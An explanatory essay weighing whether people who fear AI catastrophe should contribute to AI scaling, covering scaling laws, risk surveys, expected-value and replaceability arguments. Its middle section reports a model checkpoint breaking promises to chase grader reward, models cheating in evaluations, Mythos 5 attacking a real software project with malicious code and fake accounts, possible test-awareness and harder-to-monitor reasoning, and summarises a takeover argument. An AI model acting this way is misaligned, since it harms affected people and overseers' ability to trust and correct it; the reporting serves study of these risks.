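# Contributing to AI scaling while believing it could lead to catastrophe: how the costs and benefits are weighed

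## What it means to contribute to AI scaling, and why some who fear it still do

AI scaling means making AI systems more capable by using larger models, more data and more computing power, both in training and when customers use the systems. It is the central business of a handful of companies, and some of their employees believe it could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Those who defend taking part usually argue on cost-benefit grounds that they expect their work, especially on safety, to reduce the danger more than their presence increases it. Whether they are right depends partly on how the industry works and partly on ethics.

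### What scaling is

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, engineers run enormous amounts of text and computer code through the network. At each step the network predicts the next fragment, and a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate.

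Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or two or three weeks of work for ten thousand of the specialised chips common in 2024. Companies keep paying for larger runs because performance has improved with scale along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws.

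Companies now use computing power for more than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a company gives the model tasks with results that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software that has to pass tests. The company scores many attempts and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Companies can also use more computing power when the model answers a question. The model may write thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before its reply, or the operator may run many copies on one problem and keep the best result. Both methods let the same model solve harder problems, but each question costs more to answer.

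A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable AI systems of its time. It raises money, buys or rents chips, trains a model, tests it and sells access to it. The sales, and the investors they attract, help pay for the next, larger model. Other staff at the company study how to control the models, guard them against theft and decide when a model is safe enough to release.

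Capability work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is work whose main aim is to lower the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Because capability work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, a single project can be both, and much of the dispute comes from such projects.

### Ways of contributing

People contribute to scaling in very different ways. Roughly from the most direct to the least, they are these:

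1. Pretraining research. Researchers design larger training runs or make them cheaper, and those who scale up reinforcement learning now belong beside them.
2. Chips and data centres. Engineers who design processors, build the halls that house them and secure the electricity are supplying the raw material of scaling, often to careful and careless companies alike.
3. Product work. Designers, engineers and sales staff turn a model into something people will buy, which brings in revenue and investors.
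4. Safety research that makes models more useful. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to control, and it also sells better.
5. Investment. Shareholders and lenders supply money for chips and salaries.
6. Paying for the product. A subscription of $20 a month gives the company $240 a year, and adds one more user to the figures it shows investors.

How directly someone contributes to AI scaling is different from how much they contribute. A large investor may speed up a company far more than a junior researcher does, even though the researcher works more directly on the model.

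When the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated its 2023 guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in August 2024, it judged that scaling up models is probably the technical work that does most to hasten transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a vast scale. It rated later work, such as fine-tuning a finished model or building applications, as less likely to have that effect directly. That rating is now dated, because work on a model after pretraining has since become a main route to new abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In the original 2023 version of the guide, 80,000 Hours also warned that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising roles tend to add to hype and acceleration.

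Most of the debate is about jobs at frontier companies, particularly for researchers and engineers. Some do capability work and hope that helping a more careful company, or reaching a more influential position, will justify it. Others do safety work and worry that it also helps the company advance. Investors and subscribers face the same question, but their case gets less attention.

### How common the combination is

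AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. These figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

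The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but opinion may have changed less than that. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them change their answers. One wording of the question had already drawn a median of 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Researchers also disagree with one another. In another survey of researchers from December 2024, also with a median of 10%, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

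Asking the question differently gives a calmer, or at least a different, picture. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, of 3,718 answers, about 3% named existential risk and about 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or propaganda that is already happening. But it does suggest that most researchers produce an estimate of extinction risk when surveyed, and that few organise their thinking around it.

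Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as any event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. This definition includes disasters well short of extinction and excludes a loss of control that kills no one. The median expert put the chance of AI directly causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. There are no past cases from which to calculate these odds, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that no scientific method exists for working them out.

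The AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. Their public statements are better evidence of what they think. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

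Some employees have been more specific about the danger without announcing that they were leaving. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade, The Irish Times reported. The same week, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried that AI would kill everyone.

Their employers talk in similar terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the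 insiders' shorthand for a personal estimate of the risk, remarks that industry leaders cite such figures and keep building anyway.

That remark needs some qualification after September 2026, when Amodei published an essay saying that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. Altman's offer depended on what competitors did, and a company can hold that position for a long time while continuing to train larger models.

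Jacob Coxon, a critic who resigned from Anthropic that month, gave one explanation for why they go on. In posts quoted by TechSpot, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. People who stay may describe their motives differently, though many would probably recognise this one.

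Safety researchers also have a more practical reason to work at a frontier company. 80,000 Hours points out that they may have stronger models to study, more computing power and more expert colleagues there than they would outside, and that those who write safety policies work next to the people who have to follow them. The jobs are also prestigious and very well paid, which gives people a motive to find the other reasons convincing but doesn't make those reasons false.

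### The decision as a sum

The usual way to weigh uncertain goods against uncertain harms is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a dam operator can open the gates before a storm, with a 90% chance of saving 10 lives and a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 lives saved, so by this measure the operator should open the gates. If the true chance of the bad outcome is 20%, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or 2 lives lost, so a fairly small error in the probabilities reverses the recommendation.

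Someone deciding whether to work on scaling needs to estimate their marginal effect, which is the difference between what happens if they join and what happens if they stay away. This can differ from the average effect per person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people working on scaling together raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of one chance in 100,000 per person. One person's marginal effect could be close to zero if the company would otherwise hire someone just as good, or well above the average if the company is short of exactly their skill. Even the small average figure matters, because one chance in 100,000 of killing eight billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths.

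For somebody who fears scaling and is thinking of contributing to it, the decision then comes down to an inequality with a condition attached:

*Contribute only if the expected reduction in risk from what you do there exceeds the expected increase from the speed-up, and no better option is open.*

The speed-up is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the contribution. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies contribute to this speed-up. It suggests avoiding work that mainly hastens transformative AI, though it allows for exceptions.

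The condition about other options is easy to forget. If a researcher's safety work inside a company would cut the risk by three chances in a million and the speed-up would add one, the job has a net benefit of two and passes the first half of the test. But if the same researcher could cut the risk by two and a half chances in a million at a university, with no speed-up, the company job fails the second half. These figures are also invented, and nobody has real ones that precise.

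Both sides of the inequality measure only risk. Someone who also values the medicines or wealth that earlier AI might bring would have to add those benefits to the calculation.

To use the test, a person has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is as things stand and how much their work would lower that chance. They also have to estimate how many days or weeks they would speed up AI scaling by, and how much danger each week would add. They then have to consider how much of the good and the harm would have happened anyway if someone else had taken the job. Finally, they have to estimate the value of their best alternative, which might be a job at a government institute, a nonprofit research organisation or a university.

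## Does scaling alone drive the risk?

Someone who says that scaling is what makes AI dangerous may mean one of three things. The first is that scaling is enough, so if companies keep scaling, they will eventually build a system able to cause a catastrophe. The second is that scaling is the largest cause at the margin, so slightly less of it would lower the risk more than slightly more of anything else, such as safety research. The third is that scaling is the only cause, and nothing else people do changes the odds. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two. The distinction matters when weighing costs and benefits, because safety work can outweigh the harm of speeding up scaling only if something besides scale affects the risk.

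### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as its training grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the fragment that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted this equation:

*L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α*

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a version with an added constant in 2022, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the later form as:

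*L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)*

Loss cannot fall below the constant L∞, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. The rest of the loss, called excess loss, shrinks by the same proportion every time compute grows by a given factor. The exponent α is usually small, so reducing excess loss takes a lot more compute. If α were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the excess loss, and halving it would take about a million times as much compute.

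Companies have paid for much of that. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six times), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. With the same illustrative exponent, a 10,000-fold increase would remove only 37% of the excess loss. Yet over those years language models went from writing passable paragraphs to completing multi-step cyberattacks on simulated networks, so a modest fall in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

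The equation doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that a company cannot tell from a fixed pretraining budget how well the finished model will perform, because later training and the choice of data also matter. The same paper finds that the best score a company can attain on a test follows a fairly simple S-shaped curve as compute grows. Scale therefore helps predict a model's ability, at least on existing tests, but not what the model will do with that ability.

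### How much of the progress comes from compute

AI systems also improve because researchers find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They treated this gain as the same for small and large models. They also considered whether new algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale, and judged that effect negligible.

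Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from published work that other innovations added less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

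The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes: the move to transformers, and the 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that companies should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. These estimates require a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

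If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, because the most valuable algorithms were worth much less without scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, even AI systems that automated AI research could not advance very far without more chips. But companies already have a great deal of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that, if algorithmic gains depend on scale, a new algorithm might add more capability at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. Stopping the growth of compute would then slow progress but not necessarily end it.

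In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used exam-style test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate the effect of compute separately from the effects of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry were worth a factor of 7.5.

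Algorithms mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers. This is important for misuse because one or two companies may first develop a dangerous ability through a very large training run, and better algorithms may then let people who could never have afforded that run develop it too. Someone who makes small models more efficient may therefore add to the danger while barely advancing the frontier.

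However, the Mertens figures leave out reinforcement learning, because the team calculated compute from each model's size and the amount of its training text. Their data also stop just as reinforcement learning was starting to matter. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Reinforcement learning is a form of scaling too, but pretraining compute has become a poorer guide to ability.

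Industry-wide estimates do not clearly show whether compute or algorithms contribute more to AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. At the top of that range, algorithms contribute as much as compute does.

It is plausible that scaling alone is enough to produce dangerous capability, but nobody has tested this cleanly, because companies have never scaled up for years while holding their algorithms fixed. There is good evidence that scaling was the largest marginal cause of frontier capability up to early 2025. Showing that it is also the largest marginal cause of risk requires a further argument, because a catastrophe takes more than a capable system.

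### Three conditions for a catastrophe

For an AI system to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable enough. It also has to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or else someone has to misuse it. And the safeguards have to fail, including the monitoring, the limits on what the system can reach and the ability to shut it down. The probability of catastrophe over some period is therefore:

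*Risk = P(capable) × P(misaligned or misused, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if both)*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions being met, so multiplying them is valid even when the conditions influence one another. The table shows three ways one starting situation might develop as capability rises. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Capable enough | Misaligned or misused | Safeguards fail | Risk |
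|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Safety improves a lot | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Safety improves a little | 40% | 45% | 45% | 8.1% |
| Better aligned, harder to monitor | 40% | 30% | 60% | 7.2% |

The chance of a sufficiently capable system doubles in every case. The total risk still falls if safety improves a lot, but it rises if safety improves only a little, even though each individual system is safer than before. For the total risk to stay the same, the product of the other two probabilities has to halve from 25% to 12.5%, for example by each falling from 50% to about 35%. In the last row, better alignment doesn't make up for weaker monitoring.

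In this breakdown, the largest cause can also change over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sufficiently capable system is already 95% likely within the period and the other two probabilities are 50%. Raising the 95% to 100% would increase the risk from about 24% to 25%, while halving the chance of misalignment or misuse would cut it to about 12%. At that stage, more scaling would mainly affect when the danger arrives and how much the system could do.

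Scaling could still be the only cause if it also determined the other two probabilities. For example, more capable models might always behave worse, or always be able to defeat their safeguards, whatever their developers did. Whether this is true is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence.

### Whether conduct depends on training as well as size

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They asked whether the model had learned to do what its developers wanted or to do whatever earned a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its attempts. The two are hard to tell apart because a grader usually rewards what the developers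 want.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of each saved version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior far more in the later version, although the network was the same size.

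This is good evidence that size is not the only cause of the risk. But a longer reinforcement learning run is also a form of scaling, and here it made conduct worse. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to increase in future models. They also warn that ordinary safety training may not remove it, because a model that is good at guessing what its grader will reward can score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the run did not include the safety training that companies normally add before release.

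Comparisons between finished models give less clear results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or leaving its permitted scope to reach the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model cheated sometimes, but more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. It adds that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

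A more serious case came in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

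Anthropic restarted the episode from one point in the transcript with Mythos 5 and three other models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for the others, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found that Mythos 5 reasoned its way towards convenient conclusions more often than less capable Claude models did, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. On its own, that finding would fit the idea that misconduct grows with capability.

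However, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, which does not fit that idea. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have been better at noticing that they were being tested. If they were only noticing the test, the chance of misalignment may not have fallen, and researchers would have become worse at measuring it. The problem is not limited to one company, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar results in other providers' models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

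OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that some parts of the risk can fall while others rise in the same model. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, significantly better than its predecessor did, which should make misuse less likely. But AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which weakens one of the safeguards (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). These changes can't be combined into a single figure for risk, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that risk depends only on capability.

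### The case that enough capability is enough for disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before the current boom, would not find this evidence very reassuring. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every mental task, with anything like present methods will cause human extinction. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

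1. Developers do not design a model's aims. They train it until it performs well, and no one understands the result well enough to say what it is aiming at.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals persistently and works around obstacles.
3. Those goals will probably differ from the intended ones. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans went on to invent contraception and sweeteners without calories.
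4. For most possible goals, a superintelligence would do better by taking control of the resources humans depend on, and it would be able to do so.
5. Developers cannot learn by trial and error at that point, because the first serious failure would also be the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that two of the three conditions, misalignment and the failure of safeguards, approach a 100% chance once capability is high enough, so the total risk almost equals the chance that somebody builds such a system. In their view, the state of present methods is also a cause, because they would expect a different result from methods that let developers understand and choose a system's aims. But they doubt that anyone will find such methods in time without a halt to development.

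The comparison with evolution is probably the easiest part of the argument to attack. Evolution had no intentions and could not look inside a brain, whereas developers can choose the training data, examine a model's internal activity, test it in thousands of invented situations and train it again. Evolution also did not fail completely, since many people choose to have children or care about the ones they have. A model with somewhat wrong aims might still keep firm limits against killing people.

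Another reply, to the final step, is that if capability grows gradually, developers will have many chances to find and correct failures in systems too weak to be catastrophic, as AISI found failures in Mythos 5. They can also use weaker models that they trust to monitor stronger ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that could take over faces a choice no weaker system has faced, and that its good behaviour beforehand may only show that it knew what its testers wanted. The o3 experiment gives this worry some support, since Højmark and colleagues found a model whose honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. But they detected this without having to ask the model, and developers who can detect a fault have some chance of correcting it.

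The main question is whether training will still shape how AI systems behave once they are much more capable than people. The evidence that it does so far comes from systems that humans can still mostly restrain, so confidence in either direction about more capable systems rests on extrapolation. Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that present methods could fail with such systems, but a weaker case that they almost certainly will.

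### What each answer implies

If scale were the only cause of the risk, safety work would not be expected to reduce it. A safety researcher at a frontier company would then have only their contribution to speeding up AI to weigh, and the only choice left would be whether to make AI arrive faster or slower.

Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares reaches nearly the same conclusion about most current safety work. They would see little value in patching the faults of current models, but they would think research that might replace current methods could be very valuable. They would also value slowing down, because it would give that research time.

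If scaling is the largest cause of the risk but not the only one, there are again both costs and benefits to weigh, and they depend partly on the kind of work a person does. The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that money and chips usually advance the frontier more than any one developer's techniques do. But a rare idea, such as the transformer, can still matter enormously, especially to the companies with the most compute.

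The three-part breakdown also shows roughly how much safety work would offset a given gain in capability. Suppose a team's work raises the chance of a sufficiently capable system from the table's invented figure of 20% to 20.2%, a relative increase of 1%. To keep the overall risk unchanged, the team has to cut the product of the other two probabilities by about 1% in relative terms, from 25% to roughly 24.75%. The same proportion applies to one person whose effects on capability and safety are thousands of times smaller.

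## What changes if one person stays out

If a researcher turns down a job at a frontier company, the company may hire the next candidate instead. Much of the harm and good the researcher would have done there would then happen anyway.

A person's counterfactual impact, also called their marginal effect, is the difference that their decision makes. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if that person declined it. In Koehler, Todd and colleagues' podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), Benjamin Todd, then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, suggests measuring this with a replaceability factor, which is a person's true impact divided by the impact they appear to have. If a doctor's operations save 100 people, but other doctors would have saved 90 of them anyway, the doctor's true impact is 10 lives and the factor is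 0.1. Despite its name, a low factor means that the person is easy to replace. The factor is 0 if someone else would have done all the work just as well, and 1 if nobody else would have done it.

### MacAskill's argument

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less able, who might save nine. Sophie would then save only one extra life a week by taking the job. MacAskill argues that she would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away, since whoever would otherwise have earned that salary would probably have kept it.

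MacAskill then extends the argument to jobs that many people consider harmful. In this version, Sophie can become an engineer at a petrochemical company:

1. The objection to the job is that it harms people, by adding to carbon emissions.
2. The job is competitive, so if Sophie declines it, somebody else will take it.
3. Sophie would cause no more emissions than that person would. She might even cause less, because she cares about the harm and the typical petroleum engineer does not.
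4. Nobody is therefore worse off because Sophie took the job.
5. Sophie would donate much of her salary, and her replacement would not.
6. Some people are therefore better off and nobody is worse off, so the job is a better choice than a harmless one that pays much less.

An engineer who does capability work and gives half their salary to outside safety research could use this argument almost unchanged. In one respect it fits AI better than it fits some of MacAskill's own cases. A trader who speculates on wheat hurts different people from those a replacement would have hurt, so some people are worse off because of that trader. MacAskill thinks the trader must therefore either do less damage than the replacement or do far more good than harm. This complication mostly disappears with human extinction, which would kill everyone no matter who helped cause it.

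The third step fits AI much less well. A petrochemical engineer can be excellent at the job without emitting more carbon than a colleague. But a capability researcher's output is the AI progress they fear, so being better than the replacement means speeding AI up more. Employers also try to hire the person who will be best at the job. The researcher could work badly on purpose. MacAskill mentions Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But a researcher who does this at a frontier company is unlikely to keep the salary for long or gain any influence.

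### What the simple comparison leaves out

80,000 Hours promoted the idea of replaceability in its early years and retreated from it in 2015. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd wrote that the argument shows only that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty. The best candidate may be far better than the runner-up. A runner-up who doesn't get the job can do something else, which has effects of its own. And even if someone's true impact is half of what it appears to be, a job that looks very harmful may still do a lot of harm. Todd apologised for the earlier, simpler account, which the charity had sometimes used as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

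Todd (2012), in the master's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the direct comparison between a person and their replacement the Simple Analysis. This comparison leaves out the job the replacement would otherwise have done, which someone else would fill in turn. A proper analysis has to add up the effects at every link of this chain.

Suppose Ana takes a capability job that Ben would otherwise have had. Ben then takes a job at a rival AI company that Chloe would otherwise have had, and Chloe goes to work for a bank. Suppose also that Ana's work speeds AI up by 10 units, Ben's by 9 and Chloe's by 6 (invented figures). Comparing Ana only with Ben puts her counterfactual impact at 10 − 9, or 1. But the AI industry has gained Ana and lost Chloe, so her impact is 10 − 6, or 4. If Ben had instead filled a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the industry would have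 lost nobody, and Ana's impact would be the full 10, even though the company could have hired Ben in her place.

Nobody can trace every link in practice. A shortcut from economics is to ask how many jobs one more willing worker adds to a whole field, which is the question in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*. An extra applicant pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers respond by going elsewhere. In the standard model, the result is:

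*Extra jobs = d / (s + d)*

Here d is the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages, and s is the elasticity of supply, meaning how strongly the number of willing workers responds. If the two are equal, one more worker adds half a job. If s is 7 and d is 3, the worker adds 0.3 of a job, and someone else would have done the other 0.7.

Even one applicant can affect wages. If 1,000 extra applicants would change how many people companies hire, then one extra applicant has, on average, a thousandth of that effect. Usually one more applicant changes nothing, but occasionally one leads a company to create a post.

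The effect varies widely between fields. Where a professional body fixes the number of places, as it does for British barristers, one more entrant adds almost nothing. Where workers can easily use their skills elsewhere, 80,000 Hours expects an entrant to add less than half a job. It expects more than half where people strongly prefer the field, as in charity work, and close to a whole job for rare specialists.

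Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks even this understates what one person adds at some companies. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, hires every good enough applicant it can find, so one more adds an employee without displacing anyone. Kuhn also thinks hiring decisions are so opaque that people can seldom work out how replaceable they are, and so shouldn't use replaceability as a general excuse.

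Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that someone still has to decide what counts as good enough. If more good people enter finance, Christiano expected firms to gradually raise their hiring standards, which would offset some of the newcomer's effect. Christiano also said that not knowing how hiring works is no reason to assume each person adds a whole job, and that he would default to supply and demand instead. This seems right as a starting point, but supply and demand describes how a market settles over many years, and a frontier company may grow several times over before that happens. Todd, commenting on the same post, guessed that a new entrant to an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

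### From the founder to the thousandth engineer

How much a person speeds up AI depends more on whether they work in the industry than on which company they join. If Anthropic turns down a researcher who then joins Google DeepMind, the researcher still does capability work.

A founder is usually hard to replace. Without them the company might not exist, or might start a year later with less money. But some of its researchers, chips and investors would have gone to other AI companies, so the founder's counterfactual impact is smaller than everything the company does. (Founders often add that a worse company would have taken their place, which is a claim about the race between companies as well as about staffing.)

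Early employees can also matter more than you would expect from their job titles. Koehler and colleagues discuss how adding a person to a small organisation lets everyone specialise, so each new hire can at first contribute more than the last, before returns diminish. Early employees also choose methods that later ones inherit, and often do the hiring.

At a fast-growing company, even the thousandth engineer may add nearly one whole person to its staff for several years, although the company already has 999 others and probably many applications. Todd gives the example of a start-up with 50 employees that could in theory use 1,000. Until it reaches that size, it may hire everyone who meets its hiring standard, limited mainly by how many newcomers its managers can handle. In 2020, Todd thought something similar was true of safety researchers, because DeepMind and OpenAI had the money to hire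 more people who were good enough.

A specialist might be one of only a few dozen people who know how to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips. If that person declines the job, the post may stay empty for months while a large team waits. Their refusal can then remove more than one average employee's work from the project, because other people's work depends on theirs.

Even when many people apply for a job, the person hired may be hard to replace. Todd expects ability in skilled work to be very unequal, with larger gaps near the top than in the middle, so the best of several hundred applicants may be well ahead of the second best. Todd thinks the best could plausibly have twice the impact of the next person. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, which is probably more informative than any general theory.

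### One researcher's speed-up, step by step

To see how these considerations fit together, suppose that 10,000 equally able researchers do all the world's capability work, and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of their number. Returns therefore diminish, and four times as many researchers would make progress only twice as fast. Now suppose that one more person joins for three years.

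1. With 10,001 researchers instead of 10,000, progress is √(10,001 / 10,000), or about 1.00005 times as fast. That is an increase of 0.005%.
2. Three years contain 3 × 365 × 24 = 26,280 hours.
3. The extra progress is therefore worth 26,280 × 0.00005, or about 1.3 hours.
4. Those 1.3 hours assume that the field gains a whole person. If taking the job adds only 0.3 of a person, the speed-up is 0.3 × 1.3 hours, or about 24 minutes.

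After three years, the field is 24 minutes ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If it then returns to its old pace, powerful AI arrives 24 minutes sooner. The 0.3 is also invented, though it lies within Todd's range and would suit engineers who could easily find work outside AI. It covers only the job market, because the square root already accounts for diminishing returns. Lowering the 0.3 because an extra researcher achieves less in a crowded field would count those diminishing returns twice.

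The same method gives very different answers for other people. In the table, the founder's company employs 1,000 researchers, 700 of whom would otherwise have done capability work elsewhere. The early hire and the specialist each contribute as much to progress as several ordinary researchers. All the inputs are again invented.

| Person | Net researchers added to the field | Speed-up over three years |
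|---|---|---|
| Thousandth engineer | 0.3 | 24 minutes |
| Early hire | 5 | 6.6 hours |
| Rare specialist | 20 | 26 hours |
| Founder | 300 | 16 days |

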